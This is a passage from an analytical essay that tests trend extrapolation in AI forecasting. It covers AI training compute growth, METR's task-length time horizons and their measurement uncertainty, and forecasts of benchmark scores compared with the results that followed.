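Changes in the growth rate over time also mattered. From AlexNet to the largest training run OpenAI lists for 2015, for a speech recogniser called Deep Speech 2, compute doubled only about every seven months. Nearly all the acceleration came in 2016 and 2017, when researchers learned to use far more chips at once. AlexNet had needed only two graphics cards, so researchers could add much more hardware before cost became a problem.

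OpenAI expected cost to become the limit eventually. It estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. A 3.4-month doubling multiplies compute by 11.5 each year. If the price of computing halves every two years, spending must still grow eightfold a year, which takes it from $5 million to $1 trillion in less than six years. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, warned within two months of OpenAI's analysis that such growth would soon become unaffordable. Extended to 2025, OpenAI's trend line implies a single training run costing around $35 trillion, almost a third of the world's yearly economic output, assuming a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second costs about $2 an hour to use.

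The spending limit made the trend line's projection for 2025 impossible, but it doesn't explain why growth paused in 2018, when a big company could still easily afford the largest training runs. Growth may have paused because other kinds of AI couldn't yet use so much compute as effectively as AlphaGo Zero, which could generate its own training data by playing against itself.

### Did the early points look different?

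If short-lived trends were more irregular from the start, their early volatility could serve as a warning. The table compares five early series and applies the random walk with drift to each. The AI figures use the largest training run OpenAI lists for each year.

| Series | Drift | Volatility | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, 1959–1965 | 0.68 | 0.18 | About ten more years at nearly the same rate, then half |
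| Cost per genome, 2001–2006 | −0.44 | 0.20 | A much faster fall, then a slower one |
| Solar module price, 1975–1980 | −0.26 | 0.08 | An immediate slowdown |
| Processor clock speed, 1990–2000 | 0.38 | 0.24 | Four more years of growth, then almost none |
| AI training compute, 2012–2017 | 2.5 | 2.2 | A three-year pause, then slower growth |

AI training compute grew much less steadily. Its record rose by 10% in one year and almost 300-fold in another, a difference that is easy to miss on a graph that spans a factor of 300,000. Because growth varied so much and the data cover only five yearly changes, the 95% prediction interval three years ahead extends a factor of several hundred thousand above and below the forecast. The outcome for 2020 lies well inside the interval, but so would almost any other. Readers who saw the interval in 2018 would have known that the line was useless for forecasting.

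The other four series show no such warning sign. Solar prices had the steadiest start, then slowed immediately. Clock speed was only slightly more volatile than Moore's chips, and with so few points that difference could easily be chance. Ten yearly changes in clock speed give a 95% interval for 2010 of 6 to 740 gigahertz, which misses the actual speed. Allowing for correlated shocks, as in the solar forecast, lowers the bottom of the interval to about 3 gigahertz, just low enough to include the actual speed.

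Quantities outside the series gave a better warning of a slowdown. Chips used more power as they got faster, each bit on a disk had to fit into a smaller magnetic area, and AI training runs cost more. Forecasters could measure these quantities and ask how long they could keep changing. But a rising cost does not always end a trend. Yu noted in 1996 that the price of a factory for Intel's most advanced processors had risen from $200 million to $2 billion in ten years. Chip factories now cost tens of billions, but transistor counts have kept rising because the market for chips grew enough to pay for them.

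## AI task length: the seven-month doubling of 2025 and what followed

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tracks how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 the length was nearly four times what that trend implied. But METR changed its set of tasks twice in those twenty months, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

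### From timed attempts to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

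METR first paid professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, and timed them. It used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. On tasks of a minute or longer, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Where METR had no usable time, a researcher or outside expert estimated one.

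AI models then attempted the same tasks, several times each, and a program marked each attempt. For each model METR fitted a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β),

where L is the human length of the task, and h and β are estimated separately for each model. When L equals h, the fraction is one half, so h is the length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR calls it the 50% time horizon. The steepness β determines how quickly success falls off. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time was roughly a fifth of h, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

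A model's time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

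The last step is an ordinary trend extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the release dates of 13 leading models from 2019 to 2025 and fitted a straight line. On that line, the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They extended the line to forecast that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. They added that growth might have sped up in 2024.

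### The forecast after twenty months

The best model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. The table extends that hour at two rates, the seven-month doubling and the four-month doubling fitted to models released between mid-2024 and spring 2025. The measured horizons up to GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the next comes from *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), an interview with a METR researcher. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the last comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

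| Model and release | Task set | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 1.0 | 1 h 6 min | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 32 min |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 1.0 | 1 h 29 min | 2 h | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.0 | 1 h 38 min | 2 h 23 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 1.0 | 2 h 12 min | 4 h | 4 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1.1 | 3 h | 6 h 44 min | 12 h |
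| Best public model, November 2026 | 2 | 7 h 15 min | 32 h | 27 h |

After twenty months, the trend line that assumed a seven-month doubling time was too low by a factor of 3.7. The line that assumed a four-month doubling time was within 20% of the result, although it was fitted to only about a year of data, compared with six years for the seven-month line. In the solar forecasts, by contrast, the longer record gave the better forecast.

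The outcome of 27 hours is also outside the range implied by the paper's error bar on the slope, where doubling times of 249 and 171 days give horizons of 5.5 and 12 hours. A random walk with drift, fitted to six yearly changes and projected 1.67 years ahead, has a 95% prediction interval that extends a factor of e^(3.75K) above and below the central forecast, where K is the volatility. That interval would have included 27 hours if K was at least 0.35.

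A volatility of 0.35 would have seemed plausible in 2025. It means that in a typical year the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 to 4.7, around an average of 3.3. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025, which correspond to yearly growth by factors of 3.9 and 6.5. So the miss was probably an ordinary one for a trend with this much variation, and a forecaster who had calculated a prediction interval would have seen that such a miss was possible.

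The forecast for month-long tasks now looks too late. A horizon of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At the old doubling time of seven months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in mid-2028, just before the forecast range begins. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report, it would reach that length in about September 2027.

That 3.6-month doubling time doesn't quite match the table. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months is a doubling every 4.2 months, while a doubling every 3.6 months would have produced 47 hours. A trend line fitted to many models need not pass through any two of them, and the two figures also come from different sets of tasks.

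### A measure that changed during the test

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which left little room to measure better models. Time Horizon 1.1, released in early 2026, kept the method but raised the number of tasks to 228. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the release, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and METR estimated much faster progress as a result.

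The new set was soon too easy as well. It contained no task longer than 30 hours, and Cotra counted only 19 software tasks with an estimated length above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, few failures remain for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to one half. The logistic curve then has to be extended to lengths with hardly any tasks, so the newest point on the trend is itself partly an extrapolation. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

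METR replaced its task set again in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this second major version added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. The 27-hour figure comes from the new tasks whose answers METR can check.

The one-hour horizon on the first task set and the 27-hour horizon on the third are therefore not exactly comparable. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same human length, and the old set would have given a horizon twice as long, the comparable figure would be 54 hours and the doubling time 3.5 months. If the new tasks are easier, and the old set would have given a horizon half as long, the figure would be 13.5 hours and the doubling time 5.3 months. Growth would match the seven-month line only if the change of tasks had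 inflated the horizon by a factor of 3.7. A modest change in difficulty would not have that large an effect, so growth was very probably faster than the 2025 line, but the exact rate is much less certain.

The measure of what it costs to sequence a genome also changed in 2008, when NHGRI raised the number of times that machines had to read each base. A statistician can connect two versions of a measure by applying both to the same items. METR did this for Time Horizon 1.1 by recalculating the horizons of older models, which puts all the points on one graph on the same scale. But a forecast made under the old version still has to be converted before anyone can score it.

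The selection of models adds a smaller uncertainty. METR warns that its list doesn't include all of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Omitting a model that set a record can make progress seem to have come later than it did.

### How uncertain is one point?

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's task length at 4 hours 50 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is about 11 times the lower, a difference equal to about two years of growth at a doubling every seven months. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours.

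METR calculates these intervals with a bootstrap: it draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, with some appearing twice and others not at all, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the set. In a research note of March 2026, METR called this the most important source of uncertainty. The note then examined errors that the intervals leave out, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example:

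| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 h |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because better performance on short tasks *lowers* the horizon. A logistic curve that fits the hard tasks well predicts near-perfect success on very easy ones, but models occasionally fail those. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve can be steeper and reach 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curve shapes changed the horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

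The correction in the third row is for errors in estimates of how long tasks take people. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to include many whose length is overestimated, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the times, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The note describes the result as very uncertain.

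Anthropic, the model's developer, told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Nearly all of the difference between results on the public and private tasks came from a handful of research-engineering tasks at which this model was unusually good. A few tasks can therefore move a leading model's horizon by hours.

Most of these alternatives give a lower horizon than the published one, but all fall within or at the edge of the published interval. That is reassuring about the interval but not about the point estimate, the part of the graph most readers remember.

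### Why the slope is steadier than the points

A large error in every point does not necessarily produce a large error in the slope. If all the human times were double their true values, every horizon would be doubled too. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole line up and leaves its slope unchanged.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

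The long span of the data also makes the doubling time less sensitive to an error in the last horizon. Six years at a doubling every seven months is about ten doublings, so if that horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the count changes by one and the doubling time becomes 6.4 or 7.8 months. The same error changes the doubling time much more over a single year. The rise from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is a doubling every 3.2 months. With the corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time is 3.9 months, and with 5 hours 20 minutes it is 4.7 months.

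The long-run growth rate is well measured, but the claim that growth has recently accelerated to a particular rate is less certain. Some errors affect old and new models differently. METR found that errors in the human times made little difference to the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, which made recent growth look faster than it was.

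The graph may also understate growth. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded lengths of the long tasks are too short compared with the rest, which makes growth look slower than it was.

### Forecasts made along the way

Several people published forecasts between the first paper and the November 2026 update. Before the summer of 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. The longest measured horizon that month was GPT-5's, at 2 hours 17 minutes. ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate, and that no single model had made a very large jump.

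On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little because growth might have sped up. The longest horizon measured by November was 27 hours, and at the current rate it would be perhaps 35 by the end of December, which is inside that range. One good forecast doesn't show that the method is reliable, but this one gave a range and a date, so it could have been proved wrong.

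Cotra abandoned the forecast after seven weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours in February, half the forecast's median with ten months to go, and in March Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The horizon in late November was 27 hours, closer to the forecast that Cotra had called much too conservative than to the March guess. Reaching 100 hours by the end of December would take almost two doublings in six weeks.

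The March revision failed even though it was a reasonable reading of the newest point. As with the last price in a short series, an error in the latest measurement counts almost twice. If growth from one hour to 12 in a year continues for ten more months, the horizon reaches 95 hours. If the horizon in February was really 7 hours 38 minutes, the same calculation gives 42 hours, and if it was 5 hours 20 minutes, it gives 22 hours. Cotra knew that the estimate was noisy and quoted its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but relied more on the tasks that the model had solved.

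The random walk with drift would treat a measurement error as a lasting shock, but the error doesn't carry over to the next model's horizon. When the points are as noisy as these, a forecast should start between the last point and the trend line. The wider the last point's interval, the closer to the line the forecast should start. But the November figure comes from a different set of tasks, so some of the gap between 100 hours and 27 may be due to the change in tasks.

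*METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, instead forecast a change in the growth rate. It put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reason was that developers had been moving a rapidly growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and that share could not keep growing so fast once it was already large. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR reported in November. The slowdown had therefore not shown up by then, although a rate fitted over several years would be slow to reflect one, and the forecast period runs through 2027.

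### Does every doubling mean the same?

A straight line on METR's graph means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Whether AI ability also grows regularly depends on how human time relates to difficulty. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that benchmark results may only rank models, showing that one is better than another but not by how much. If so, they can't be used to measure how fast AI is progressing. METR addressed this problem by using human time, since an hour is at least a unit that everybody understands.

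Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, they estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then related difficulty to human time with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the graph.

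Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flexible curve was better by dividing the tasks into five parts by type, fitting the curves to four parts and predicting the results on the fifth. Their two versions beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures. The improvement was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. This is an out-of-sample test of the points, but it does not test whether the trend through them will continue.

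They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty back into human time, and after rescaling, the scores nearly matched METR's published horizons. So the regular growth on METR's graph probably reflects regular growth in ability on these tasks, even if some of the labels in minutes are inaccurate.

Their warning about longer tasks matters more for forecasts. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. If it levels off again, horizons will shoot up with little gain in ability, and if it rises steeply, progress will seem to slow. Cotra gave a reason to expect it to level off. A project that takes a person many months is often a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each, so an AI that can reliably do the parts might manage the whole. Cotra doubted that this would work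 completely, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. The trend was fitted to tasks that take people seconds to hours, so it can't show whether difficulty will level off for longer ones.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Many people use METR's graph to forecast when AI will take over whole jobs, which METR doesn't measure. Posts that share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large part of the world's knowledge workers. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the graph doesn't support this because its human completion times are unreliable and its tasks are too unlike real work.

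METR concedes that its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would take, since the people it timed were new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. It also says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check.

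To address the objection that METR's tasks are too tidy, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. If that pattern holds for real work, the tidiness of the tasks makes the horizons too long but doesn't distort the doubling time. However, even the messier half of the benchmark tasks is fairly tidy, and Kwa and colleagues did not rule out that progress is much slower on real software engineering work.

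*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from newer data that AI task length is growing more slowly than METR's graph suggests. Naam compares an extrapolation of that graph with figures OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times the central estimate for work inside OpenAI, about 12 minutes, and 177 times the one for Google, about 9 minutes.

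Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements. METR's own 27-hour figure is for a 50% success rate. Its 80% horizons have been about five to ten times shorter, which would put the best model at roughly three to five hours, still some 13 to 27 times the OpenAI figure. A constant gap of this size would delay a forecast by a year or two without changing the slope. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies, so the gap is widening. But that claim rests on a few months of data from one company, a much shorter record than METR's.

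The November update points to a similar difference between kinds of work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, which is much harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction. The 3.6-month doubling mainly describes software tasks with checkable answers, and a forecaster who applies it to other work assumes that the same slope holds there.

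## AI benchmark scores: forecasting a number that cannot pass 100%

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of problems a model solves, which, unlike METR's time horizon, can't keep doubling. The score barely moves while nearly every problem is too hard, climbs steeply once models can solve some of them, and flattens again when only the hardest or faulty problems remain. The first scores on a new test usually come from the flat part at the bottom, so it's hard to predict from them when the steep part will begin.

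### A straight line in log-odds

Suppose the best score on a made-up test of 100 problems was 2% in the first year, 4% in the second and 8% in the third. The usual remedy for the limit at 100% is to convert each score to log-odds and fit a straight line to those:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of problems solved. The log-odds are 0 at a score of 50%, −2.44 at 8% and +2.44 at 92%. They have no upper or lower limit, so the line can go on rising while the score stays between 0 and 100%. To convert back, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

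The three scores have log-odds of −3.89, −3.18 and −2.44, a rise of about 0.72 a year. Three more years at that rate lead to −0.27, or 43%. Other curves fit the same three scores about as well and give very different forecasts:

| Assumption | Three years later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| The score gains 3 percentage points a year | 17% | 23% |
| The log-odds rise 0.72 a year | 43% | 77% |
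| The score doubles every year | 64% | 256% |

Log-odds rule out the impossible 256%, but they don't make the slope more certain. The three-year forecast would be 69% if the best model had solved one problem in the first year instead of two, and 29% if it had solved three. The limits can also differ from 0 and 100%. Guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key keep even a perfect model below 100%.

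### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

Few benchmark forecasts have both a stated probability range and a known outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned some of the earliest forecasts of AI benchmark scores. In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters had to predict the best scores on four tests on 30 June of each of the next four years. The tests included MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level. Forecasters could use any method, including trend extrapolation,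 but MATH had hardly any trend to extrapolate. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and one reader recalled that only two language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, had results.

For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported actual scores of 50.3% and 68%, both far out in the tails of the predicted distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video test and slower on resisting deliberately altered images. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which explains part of the failure. However, Steinhardt had also paid a separate group of experienced forecasters for a MATH forecast without that limit, and the 2022 score of 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

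The MATH record came out on the forecast's target date. If it had come out a day later, the forecast would have looked much better. Benchmark records often jump because one new model or training method can add tens of points.

The forecasters had expected MATH to rise by 0.7 in log-odds, and it rose by 2.6. Extrapolating that jump would have failed too, because a log-odds line through 6.9% and 50.3% gives about 95% for June 2023, when the actual record was 69.6%. Steinhardt's own forecast from July 2022 did better. The outcomes were at its 41st percentile for MATH and its 66th for MMLU, according to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). It combined overall trends with estimates of how much specific changes, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, would add. The Hypermind forecasters missed MMLU badly for a second time.

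### Three tests, two sets of forecasts for the end of 2025

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six statistical methods before using one. The simplest methods fit an S-shaped curve directly to a benchmark's scores, using either the release date or the training compute of each model. The others first fit a straight line to a general measure of ability, then convert ability into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. One such measure is a model's Elo rating, which comes from people choosing the better of two models' answers. This helps when a new benchmark has few scores, because most leading models have an Elo rating.

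They tested the methods with hindcasts on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting older models and predicting newer ones. Forecasts from the release date alone had a typical error of 12.5 percentage points, and going through Elo reduced it to 9.5. A measure that combines several benchmark scores did slightly better, at 8.2, but not all leading models had the scores it requires. In February 2025 they therefore used Elo to forecast three tests for January 2026:

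- SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems;
- Cybench, tasks from professional hacking competitions;
- RE-Bench, seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, where 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 that of a human expert.

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey on the same tests and two more. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Respondents forecast the best scores at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the outcomes.

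| Test | Score in early 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The statistical forecasts were too high once and too low twice. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that RE-Bench scores could not exceed 1.67, so the forecast for that benchmark missed by 24% of the possible range. The typical error over the three tests was about 17 points, nearly twice the error in the hindcasts. Three outcomes are too few to measure accuracy, but a larger error is unsurprising because some of the hindcasts were for only two months ahead, while the real forecasts were for eleven.

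The forecasts give 95% intervals for dates rather than scores. For RE-Bench, the forecast was a score of 1 around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed 1 by the end of 2025, near the early end of that interval, although the result covers only five of the seven problems. The interval of almost eight years accurately reflected how little the data showed, but it would have been of little help to anyone planning for 2026.

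The SWE-bench Verified and Cybench forecasts in the table assume that developers put a lot of work into the setup, meaning the software around the model, such as its tools and instructions. The RE-Bench forecast used scores from METR, which had put little work into the setup, and that may be one reason the forecast was too low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues forecast only 54% for simple setups in January 2026. A benchmark trend can therefore steepen because people get better at using models, so a forecast has to specify which setup counts.

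The survey respondents did better overall, especially on RE-Bench. Many gave 80% intervals, and an average of 81% of those intervals contained the outcome across the five benchmarks. That is almost perfect calibration, but it is much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate forecasts would be, because everyone was forecasting the same five numbers.

Some of the success on FrontierMath was also luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median of those made after was about 10 points too high. The combined median of 40% was nearly exact because it mixed the two groups. In log-odds, the record rose by 2.7 with o3 and by only 0.8 over the following year, much as progress on MATH had slowed after its jump in 2022.

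### Two tests with a single early score

Humanity's Last Exam tests reasoning in many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% on the exam and 41.3% on the freelance projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

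No curve fitted to the first scores could have forecast this, because a single score has no slope. A forecaster would have had to take the slope from other tests. A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 review had suggested doing so, pointing to LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, or by 2.5 in log-odds. MATH rose by about 3.0 in log-odds a year up to June 2022, then by 0.8 in the next year.

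Using the two MATH rates as a rough range gives 27% to 95% for Humanity's Last Exam in November 2026. The outcome is within that range, but the range is so wide that it excludes little except low scores. For the Remote Labor Index, the same rates give about 5% to 35%, and the outcome of 41.3% is above the range. In October 2025, a forecaster could have said little more than that a score of 2.5% might rise severalfold within a year.

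One more year of data improved the forecast for the exam. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points on it in one year. If they went from 8% to 38%, a log-odds line through those two scores gives 74% for November 2026, while a straight line in percentage points gives 62%. The log-odds forecast is almost exactly right, but a line through two scores on MATH had missed by 25 percentage points over a similar lead time. Claude Fable 5.2 also used tools, which can raise a score.

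The exact date can matter a lot on the Remote Labor Index. A single release almost doubled the best score in Anthropic's table, from about 21% for two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Joining many tests on one scale

Most tests become too easy within a couple of years, which leaves a short series for each. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one longer series. Their model is a version of the log-odds line:

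log-odds of the score = α · (C − D),

where C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. On a made-up test with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, GPT-4.5, with a capability of 2.09, would score 57%, and GPT-5, with 2.65, would score 88%.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores of 179 models. Some models have scores on both an old test and a new one, which makes it possible to place early and recent models on one scale even if they were never given the same test. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, to set both.

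This calculation does not use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time. The slope was 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), so a year's gain was about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

A single score can't describe everything a model does. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee separates the index by subject and finds that the overall leader was behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

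### The forecast for October 2028 and the scores since

Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. Ho and colleagues convert this into a METR time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Extrapolating from GPT-5 using only the confidence interval on the slope gives a capability of 4.1 to 4.8, but this range doesn't account for any future change of pace.

The pace had probably changed already. When they allowed the line to bend once, the slope was 0.35 before April 2024 and 0.69 after it, so 0.55 falls between the rates of a slower period and a faster one. At the later rate, the forecast for October 2028 would be 4.8. Their method for finding such bends is not very reliable, since it detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that METR's time horizon also accelerated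 in 2024, around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI now publishes the index on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models were 0.84 units apart on the old scale, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year on the new one, and the forecast for October 2028 becomes about 192. The table projects scores at that rate from GPT-5's release in August 2025 and compares them with later record scores from Epoch AI.

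| Model | Release | Line at 13 points a year | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.5 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.3 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.5 |

The line was slightly low each time, but never by more than 2.4 points, or about two months of progress. GPT-6 Astra, which entered the index after 1 September, scored 166 according to Lee. The line gives 164 for the start of September and 166 for early November. These differences are close to the precision of the index, as Epoch AI has published both 153.1 and 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The forecast has done well so far, though little more than one of its three years has passed.

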